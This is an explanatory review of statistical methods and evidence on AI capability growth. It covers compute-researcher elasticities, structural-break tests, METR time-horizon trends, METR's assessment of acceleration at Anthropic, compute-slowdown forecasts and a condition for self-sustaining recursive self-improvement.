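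| Data or method | Firm-years | Baseline | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the baseline, compute and researchers are strong substitutes. In the other version, they are close to perfect complements. The main estimate of σ in that version is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it isn't significantly different from zero. Whitfill and Wu say the robustness checks give qualitatively similar results. Most do, but changing how they calculate compute prices moves the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which turns compute and researchers from substitutes into complements.

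The biggest weakness is the measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every developer in every year. In the frontier-experiments version, the same training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation. Moving it to one side leaves a regression of headcount on training compute and relative prices. The estimate of σ then reflects only how headcount varies with prices, and the R² of 0.98 is high partly because training compute is on both sides of the original equation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that this estimate could be badly wrong.

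This also weakens their main argument against the baseline. They reason that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But when research compute is always a third of training compute, adding training compute is likely to change the estimate even if the baseline is correct.

The baseline has a different problem, which is that it mostly compares each laboratory with its own past, because it includes an effect for each firm but none for each year. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose. When two series trend like this, the estimate of σ is close to the ratio of their growth rates, just as any two exponentials fit a power law. Adding year effects would isolate the differences between laboratories, but all four bought similar chips at similar prices, so the 27 firm-years would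 leave very little variation to compare.

Later theoretical work uses the result cautiously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes compute for experiments among several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that such compute is a strong complement to researchers, but leaves this possibility out of its model. The data can't yet support a stronger claim in either direction. Records of how much compute each laboratory used for experiments would help more than another specification.

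### War production as a natural experiment

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War to separate the two causes in Nordhaus's learning curves, production experience and the passage of time. Battlefield needs largely determined this production, which rose quickly and then levelled off or fell.

Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car went from nothing in May 1943 to 400 a month by September, then dropped sharply by the following spring. Over the same period, the labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously.

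Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and regressed changes in cost on changes in experience and a constant, which represents the time trend.

| Data | Series | Correlation of experience with time | Cost reduction per doubling of experience | Time trend's share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 0.81 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.59 | 4% | 60% |
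| Contract prices by department | 7 | 0.86 | 7% | 54% |

Correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 inflate the variance of an estimate only about 1.5 to 4 times, compared with 1,000 times in the twelve-year compute example, where the correlation was 0.9995. The war data can therefore separate the two effects, and each accounts for roughly half of the fall in costs. Leaving out the time trend would have made the effect of experience look 17% too large in the first dataset and almost 80% too large in the other two.

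The results are much firmer for some products than for others. When Lafond and colleagues let each series have its own time trend, the estimates for labour hardly changed, but the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, and its standard error was large. They also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Other plausible guesses often gave the time trend a larger share, up to about 70%.

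The main assumption is that nothing else that lowers costs rose and fell with production. Military research spending also grew rapidly during the war, and Lafond and colleagues had no data on it for individual products. If it reduced costs, their estimates for both experience and time probably include some of its effect. They think the bias is limited because much of this research was meant to improve weapons rather than make them cheaper.

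To do the same for AI, a researcher would need a shock that changed some developers' compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their algorithms. Export restrictions on advanced chips are perhaps the closest candidate, since they affect developers in only some countries. But a developer that loses access to chips has a strong reason to look for more efficient algorithms or to distil other companies' models. The cut in compute would then raise its algorithmic efficiency, so comparing it with unrestricted developers would understate the importance of compute.

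## Testing whether progress has sped up

All the calculations so far treat capability as rising at a steady rate. If the rate has gone up, the average slope over the whole period understates the current rate, and forecasts based on it are too low. A speed-up could also help separate the effects of compute and algorithms, if capability accelerated but compute didn't.

### A kink in the trend

The simplest model of a speed-up is a line with a kink:

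C(t) = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) + e(t)

In a model with one change in trend, capability rises by b points a year until the date τ and by b + c points a year afterwards. If the researcher has a reason to choose τ before looking at the data, the model can be fitted by ordinary regression. The test for a speed-up is then a t-test on c, with a threshold of about 2.

Researchers usually don't know τ, so they try every possible date and keep the one with the largest t-statistic. Each date is another chance to mistake noise for a break. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would show a break in 40% of series that have none. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated thresholds that account for this search. For a change in one coefficient in a long stationary series, the threshold rises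 from 1.96 to about 2.95 when the search excludes the first and last 15% of the sample. Choosing the date by looking for a bend in a chart is also a search, even if the researcher then runs only one regression.

A kink near the end of a series is much harder to measure than one in the middle. With thirteen yearly values, the standard error of c is 0.29 times the typical shock if the kink is in the middle, 0.61 times if it is two years before the end, and 1.17 times if it is one year before the end. A yearly series therefore gives the least precise estimate of the most recent speed-up, which is the one people ask about.

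The result also depends on whether shocks fade. If capability is a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent, so a few good years can look like a steeper trend. The test should then compare average yearly gains before and after the date of the possible speed-up. Suppose capability gains 8 points a year for six years and 15 a year for the next six, and the typical shock is 4 points. The t-statistic for the speed-up is about 6 if shocks fade around a fixed trend. It is 3.0 if capability is a random walk, which barely passes the threshold for a date chosen by searching the data. Twelve years of data are rarely enough to tell which process applies.

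### How a break misleads the other tests

Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that a break in a trend can be mistaken for a unit root. If one straight line is fitted to thirteen values with the same rise from 8 to 15 points a year, but no shocks, the data lie up to 10 points above the line at both ends and 11 points below it in the middle. Regressing each year's gap from the line on the previous year's gives a ρ of 0.84, so 84% of each shock appears to persist into the next year, even though there were no shocks.

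More data don't solve this problem. Perron retested 14 long American economic series, nearly all of which earlier researchers had classed as having unit roots. After allowing for one break at the crash of 1929, he rejected a unit root in 11 of them. But he had chosen the date in hindsight. When Eric Zivot and Andrews estimated the date from the data in 1992, the evidence against a unit root became weaker for many of the series. For a change in slope halfway through a long series, the 5% threshold is −3.41 if the test leaves out the break, −3.96 if the researcher knows the date and −4.42 if the researcher must estimate it.

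A break can also make a long-run relation hard to detect. Suppose the compute slope k falls from 5 to 4 when developers change how they train models, while the logarithm of effective compute rises by 3 a year. If we fit a regression with a single slope of 4.5, the gap between actual and fitted capability grows by 1.5 points a year before the change and shrinks by 1.5 a year after it. Because of this drift, the Engle–Granger test may not detect cointegration, even though capability followed effective compute closely throughout.

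Allan Gregory and Bruce Hansen dealt with this in 1996 by letting the intercept and slope shift at an unknown date. The researcher runs the Engle–Granger test for every possible date and keeps the most negative statistic. With one explanatory series, the long-sample threshold then goes from about −3.3 to −4.95. With twelve years of data, the typical statistic was only 1.5 to 2.0 in absolute size, so the test already had little chance of finding a relation, and allowing for a break reduces that chance further.

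The relation might also exist in only part of the sample. In *Cointegration by Parts*, Kvist and Vera-Valdés (2026) run the same regression on many windows of the data and again use the most negative statistic. They propose three versions of the test. In the first, all windows start at the beginning of the sample. In the second, they expand backwards, and in the third, both ends can move. Only the third has power both when a relation appears partway through the sample and when one disappears.

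Kvist and Vera-Valdés applied the tests to global sea level and surface temperature from 1880 to 2019. All three rejected the hypothesis of no cointegration at the 5% level, and the flexible version found the strongest evidence in 1947–1967. A rejection means that the series are cointegrated in at least part of the sample. It doesn't show that the relation has broken down, because a lasting relation is not the null hypothesis.

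The window they found is longer than most AI series. Their rule for the maximum number of lags also fails for a window of 12 observations. It allows 7 lags, which would leave four usable years to estimate eight coefficients.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising faster in April 2024. It estimated growth of about 15 points a year after that date, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

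Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several types of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper and steeper, on four measures of capability. It used cross-validation, fitting each curve to some of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. This guards against choosing a curve that fits better only because it has more parameters. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, whose trend is two to three times as fast.

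The cause of the speed-up matters for forecasting, because a hyperbola implies that progress will keep accelerating, while a switch to a faster type of model implies a single change of pace followed by steady growth. Epoch AI's later estimate, a straight line rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, fits the second explanation better. Cross-validation may not distinguish the two if the held-out models lie between models used to fit the curve, since curves that fit equally well within that range can still give different forecasts for next year.

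The estimated break, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. Capability jumped with the o1 models, and because a kinked line can't jump, the best-fitting line may steepen before they arrived. A regression that allows a jump as well as a change in slope could put the break later and estimate a smaller change in slope.

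The current edition of the index is a poor basis for repeating the test. It starts with GPT-4, and the top score barely rose over the next year, so almost any normal growth afterwards would look like acceleration. GPT-4 may have been above the trend when it was released. Estimating the earlier rate reliably requires models from before 2023, which the index leaves out.

### How the start date changes the doubling time

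METR's time horizon goes back to 2019, which makes it better suited to this question. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In its January 2026 update, the doubling time depended heavily on which year the calculation started from. The last column of the table applies each rate to a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

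| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 33 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 83 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected some recent horizons downwards by up to 20%, which would make the shortest doubling time somewhat longer. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 110 days, up from about 3x a year before 2024.

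The three periods in the table overlap, and the shorter ones give less precise estimates, so the differences between them are not a test for a break. If models were released at a constant rate, the standard error of a slope would be about 6.5 times as large over two years as over seven. Developers have released models more often recently, which offsets some of this loss of precision. The sensible test is to fit a line with a kink to the logarithm of the horizon, using a higher critical value if the researcher searched for the date of the kink.

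People do search for a breakpoint after seeing the data. METR's first suggestion of a faster pace after 2024 rested on six data points. In the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter looks for the training method that best explains the change and suggests that the breakpoint could move to the middle of 2024 if that makes more sense. Background knowledge is a legitimate reason for choosing a date, but the commenter had already seen the plot, so the ordinary significance threshold no longer applies.

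The faster rate may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for successful answers, takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Developers could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning many times over while it was still cheap, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part of the budget.

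### An S-curve fitted to the same horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as exponential growth. They used the 15 models that METR labels as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

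Here h is the time horizon, γ is its ceiling and r is the early growth rate. The date τ is the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. METR had also tried a sigmoid and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

Their sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon and they fitted the horizon itself. On a log scale, a twofold miss counts equally for every model. In minutes, predicting 8 for a model with a 4-minute horizon adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% miss on a 150-minute horizon adds 225. The last few models therefore determine the sigmoid's three parameters almost entirely.

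The two curves can look alike for years because a sigmoid far below its ceiling is nearly an exponential. If both start out growing 3.3x a year, the sigmoid falls behind like this:

| Years from the inflection point | Sigmoid as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|
| −2 | 92% |
| −1 | 77% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 23% |
| +2 | 8% |

Two years before the inflection point, the difference is far smaller than the error in a single horizon. Early data also can't determine the ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 1.9 years later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged, so the fit is almost as good, but the long-run forecast is ten times larger. As with compute and algorithms under steady growth, the data determine only a combination of the two parameters, not each one separately.

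The simple sigmoid failed to predict later models' performance. METR's time-horizon estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after the inflection date, were between one and a half and two hours. The sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at that date, so it must be roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fitted data, exceeded that ceiling at 4 hours 49 minutes.

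That figure alone is weak evidence, since its upper limit was over 20 hours and the model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes. But *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (Fox) reports that the longest horizon had reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Going from five hours to twelve took about three months, rather than the eight or nine expected from the old seven-month doubling time, so the exponential trend was also too low.

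Ge and colleagues also have a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two components:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component represents what a model can do without reasoning. The base and reasoning components each follow their own sigmoid, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, reasoning took over just as gains from larger models and more data were running out, and the two together looked like one exponential. Growth will stop unless another breakthrough of similar size occurs.

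They support this with a theorem about products of sigmoids, but the theorem doesn't quite match the data. The logarithm of a sigmoid rises ever more slowly, so a product of sigmoids can only slow down on a log chart, whereas the time horizon sped up after 2024. The fitted model can speed up because its reasoning term is 1 plus a quantity that starts near zero. The speed-up therefore comes from that choice of formula and has little to do with the theorem.

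The second model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so only later horizons can distinguish them. Fox notes, however, that 12 hours is already close to the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure. Ge and colleagues say that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their warning against extrapolating a curve because it fits well still holds, although the slowdown predicted by their simple sigmoid didn't happen.

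### METR's study of Anthropic

Public series leave out models that developers haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fills part of that gap. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

The main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This wider range allows for doubts that the confidence interval doesn't cover, such as whether AECI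 measures the right abilities.

Much of the evidence comes from the end of the series. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that without the internal models, one could still read the public record as a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate.

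If someone chose October 2025 because growth picked up then, an interval that treats the date as fixed is too narrow. METR notes that its estimate could be too high if progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, since the rate in those years is the ratio's denominator. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% above the rate measured in those years, the speed-up falls from 1.9x to 1.6x.

### Ruling out compute and crediting AI

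METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It had compute records for many parts of training, so it could check whether compute growth had risen when capability progress sped up. Outsiders can't repeat the check because Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data.

In the working equation, a higher growth rate of capability with no change in the growth of compute has to come from algorithms, in the broad sense that includes data and everything else in A. Let q be compute's share of the earlier growth in effective compute. If k stays the same, the growth rate of ln A has to rise by a factor of

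1 + 0.9/(1 − q)

With the shares of 35% and 59% implied by the two Llama slopes, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as before. This is a much larger speedup than the index's 1.9x because compute kept contributing at its old rate.

Capability can also accelerate while compute grows at the same rate as before. This can happen if a new training method raises k, so that each increase in compute adds more capability. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but compute could still account for a large part of total progress. The finding is also not direct evidence about the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

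METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If this means 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old rate of progress, AI adds 0.72 times the old rate, and Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate without it. Even if the 80% were exactly right, AI's contribution could range from 0.4 to 1.4 times the old rate, because the interval for the speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

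A regression on one company's history could not produce that 80% figure, because spending, staff and AI use all grew together. METR instead relied on judgement, informed by interviews, surveys and internal data. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in the late-2025 acceleration and that AI's share has grown since. Interviewees said AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

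In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait as long for a training run to finish.

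Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a competing explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who trace much of the speed-up to Anthropic's faster-growing spending and other inputs. Imas and Garicano don't determine how much AI itself contributed. The two explanations overlap, because buying more AI assistance is a form of spending.

### What the redactions leave open

Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

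In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam calls the lack of disclosure irresponsible. The estimate could be right in either case, but the redactions prevent anyone else from trying a different baseline or break date.

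There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that companies give it free usage and access to their models. METR had also thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because it expected diminishing returns and a continued dependence on compute. Its staff still disagree, but most who worked on the project now think the rate of progress has about doubled. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found in a companion review that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

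METR also notes that its estimate may be too high if AECI gives too much weight to tasks that are easy to verify, or if METR has underrated causes other than AI. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates have increased again recently and because AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

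A speed-up at one company also may not be a speed-up at the frontier. The best public ECI scores have followed a straight line since September 2024, with no obvious break in October 2025. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch AI's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, and that progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. Comparing internal models from several developers on one index would help separate these explanations.

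### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He uses OpenAI's and Google's published success rates for AI on real tasks inside the companies. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

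For comparison, Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons at about five points per doubling. The resulting horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap was expected, because METR times generally skilled people and a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster, but that alone would not explain all of it.

A constant gap would change the date at which AI can do a given task, but not the growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 22 months at one doubling every 4.3 months. Naam therefore puts more weight on his finding that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen, and a doubling of benchmark progress could coincide with a much smaller change in useful work.

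Five months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and the tasks may have changed. As models improve, researchers give them harder and less clearly specified work. The success rate for tasks of a given length can then stay flat even though the models would do much better on last year's tasks. Developers' choices about what to delegate bias this series in the same way that their choices about compute can bias estimates of algorithmic progress.

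Naam's data don't directly contradict METR's estimate, which concerns a different company and applies only to well-specified tasks. The data are better evidence against assuming that the speed-up extends to all AI research. To test whether it does, a developer could run each new model on the same fixed sample of real tasks, including the messy ones.

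## Forecasting capability from an estimated link

A forecaster can extend a trend in capability using only its slope over time, without knowing how much of the rise comes from compute. If the best ECI score keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will be 75 points higher in five years. The forecast holds as long as compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving as they have.

A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow needs a causal slope, which is how much capability would change if only compute changed. They also need to know whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. The table shows what happens if training compute doubles each year instead of growing fivefold. The two values of k are the lowest and highest slopes from the Llama families.

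| Assumption | Five-year gain, compute grows fivefold a year | Five-year gain, compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3.3, algorithms improve regardless of compute | 75 | 60 |
| k = 5.5, algorithms improve regardless of compute | 75 | 50 |
| Algorithms improve only as compute grows | 75 | 32 |

All three rows fit the past equally well. The slowdown forecast depends more on the assumption about algorithms than on the choice between the two slopes.

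### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the case in which algorithms follow compute. They measure capability by METR's 50% time horizon, H, so its logarithm goes on the left of the working equation:

ln H = a + k(ln T + ln A)

They then assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments, E:

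growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

Here λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If A grew faster, ideas would become harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could offset, and progress would slow again. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment has a half-life of months at compute's current growth rate.

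If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the growth rate of the time horizon is

k(1 + λ/β)g

Halving compute growth therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. This result holds only if compute, rather than research labour, constrains algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast is conditional on it.

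The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, without using k, λ or β separately. This ratio is the slope from a regression on compute alone, and it is right for predicting a slowdown only if algorithmic progress follows compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio from OpenAI's models and research spending from 2018 to 2025. They based future spending on OpenAI's projections, as reported in the press, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this scenario, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

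### The slope from two model families

If the equation is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a rising straight line whenever the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with models of different sizes from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

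A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after an adjustment for Meta training its small and large models on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute. The slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. At five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, this corresponds to an ECI slope of 3.3 points, the same as the lowest Llama slope. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures rely on Llama 3.1.

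The time horizon levels off somewhat for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope decline as compute grew, the fit improved only from 95% to 97%, but the projected delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They had adjusted this version to match the same history. Thirty data points from two model families provide little evidence of how the curve bends beyond the largest model.

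They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress with the earlier formula, s/k − g_T, where s is now the yearly growth of ln H. The estimated logarithmic rate is 1.265 a year, which is a factor of 3.5. Its 95% interval is 0.667 to 3.614, or factors of 1.9 to 37 a year. The upper end is so high because the formula divides by k.

Whitfill and colleagues note that 3.5x is close to the earlier estimate of about 3x from 231 language models. But the match depends on the period used to measure the horizon's doubling time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ln H rises by 1.19 a year, and the estimate of 1.265 implies that compute grew 3.9-fold a year. If the horizon instead doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023, algorithmic progress would be about 18x a year with the same slope and compute growth.

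### If algorithms don't depend on compute

The slope of 0.454 and the estimate of 3.5x don't rely on the assumption about experimental compute, so they would still hold if algorithms improved independently. In that case, though, capability growth would not slow in proportion to compute growth, and the projected delays would be shorter.

If compute grows 3.9-fold and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, algorithms provide 48% of the growth in effective compute. If algorithms kept improving at that rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would cut the time horizon's growth by 26% instead of 50%. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would still double about every 14 months, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model it would eventually stop growing.

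The next table assumes that the horizon has been doubling every seven months and that compute growth halves two years from now.

| Doublings to the milestone | Arrival on the old trend | Delay if algorithms follow compute | Delay if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 months | none | none |
| 5 | 35 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 8 | 56 months | 32 months | 11 months |

Delays are longer for distant milestones because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown begins. For the same reason, the published delays are longer at an 80% success rate than at 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, so it must double more times to reach a month.

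Whitfill and colleagues tried a version of their model in which human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45%, so their conclusion hardly changes. But they assumed research staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. If AI systems can do research, the supply of research labour could grow much faster, and horizon growth would depend less on compute.

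METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. This is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, unless compute for experiments grew faster. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capability.

### The error in extending a trend

Forecasts can miss by a lot even if compute growth doesn't change. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives the expected forecast error for a random walk with drift.

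Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes and τ the number of years ahead. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the m changes, and this average has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, so the error in the drift contributes K²τ²/m to the variance. The shocks still to come contribute K²τ. The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

For ten past changes, this gives the following errors. The last column is for a series whose logarithm has a typical shock of 0.2, as in the invented compute series.

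| Years ahead | Future shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/m) | Variance in units of K² | Typical error in units of K | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

In a ten-year forecast, uncertainty about the drift adds as much variance as all the future shocks combined. The researcher must also estimate K from the same ten changes. With that uncertainty included, the 95% interval runs from the central forecast divided by about 7.6 to the central forecast multiplied by about 7.6.

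Farmer and Lafond tested this approach on the costs of 53 technologies. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few for an effective unit-root test on any one of them. They therefore used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date with only the data available by then and comparing them with what happened. To pool errors across technologies and forecast horizons into a single distribution, they rescaled each error by its expected size.

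The random walk model predicted costs more accurately on average than a fixed trend did, especially a few years ahead. Its errors also suggested that good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond extended the model so that part of each shock carries over into the next year, and with enough carry-over it fitted the observed errors well. In such a model, the carry-over can nearly double the variance of a long-range forecast.

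Pooling technologies provides a record of how often similar forecasts failed, which a short AI series can't. Some of the 53 trends changed abruptly, and the errors include the effects of those breaks. Farmer and Lafond used the method to estimate a roughly 5% probability that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Applying their error distribution to AI capability would assume that capability behaves like the cost of other technologies, and nobody has tested enough AI series to know whether it does.

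The formula also doesn't cover a compute slowdown that the forecaster expects. If the slowdown lowers ln T by an amount D and algorithms continue as before, capability falls short of the trend by kD. An error in k therefore shifts the forecast by D times that error. For example, if compute doubles each year for five years instead of growing fivefold each year, D is 4.6, so an error of one ECI point in k changes the forecast by 4.6 points, in addition to any error in the trend.

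### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The compute slope also appears in calculations of whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on a product of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

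In its simplest usable form, the condition is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, where effort combines people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Efficiency and effort have each grown by a factor of about 3 a year, so the paper sets the return at ln 3/ln 3 = 1. This is valid if algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a steady rate.

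The paper uses about 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, which is the compute slope k. It defines capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so a slope of 6.5 means that the ECI rises 6.5 points for each unit rise in the logarithm of compute. Using k for algorithms assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which may not hold if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

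The response of research effort to capability is the least well known. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, the condition requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.065 points. At 15% per point, that raises research effort by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 1%. If each point raises effort by less than 15%, each turn of the loop produces a smaller gain than the one before.

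The paper compares this threshold with reports from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with a recent model. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9% to productivity, or 0.087 in natural logarithms. The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. The loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

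A loop with a strength of 0.56 still more than doubles the effect of an outside boost to research. The boost leads to a second gain 0.56 times the size of the original, then a third 0.31 times the size of the original, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original boost. Rapid progress, or even a temporary speed-up, is therefore not evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

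The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the paper acknowledges. But the average over 16 points could hide a recent increase, and in the paper's view the response is growing. The calculation also leaves out economic feedback. If better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, acceleration could continue even with a weaker research loop.

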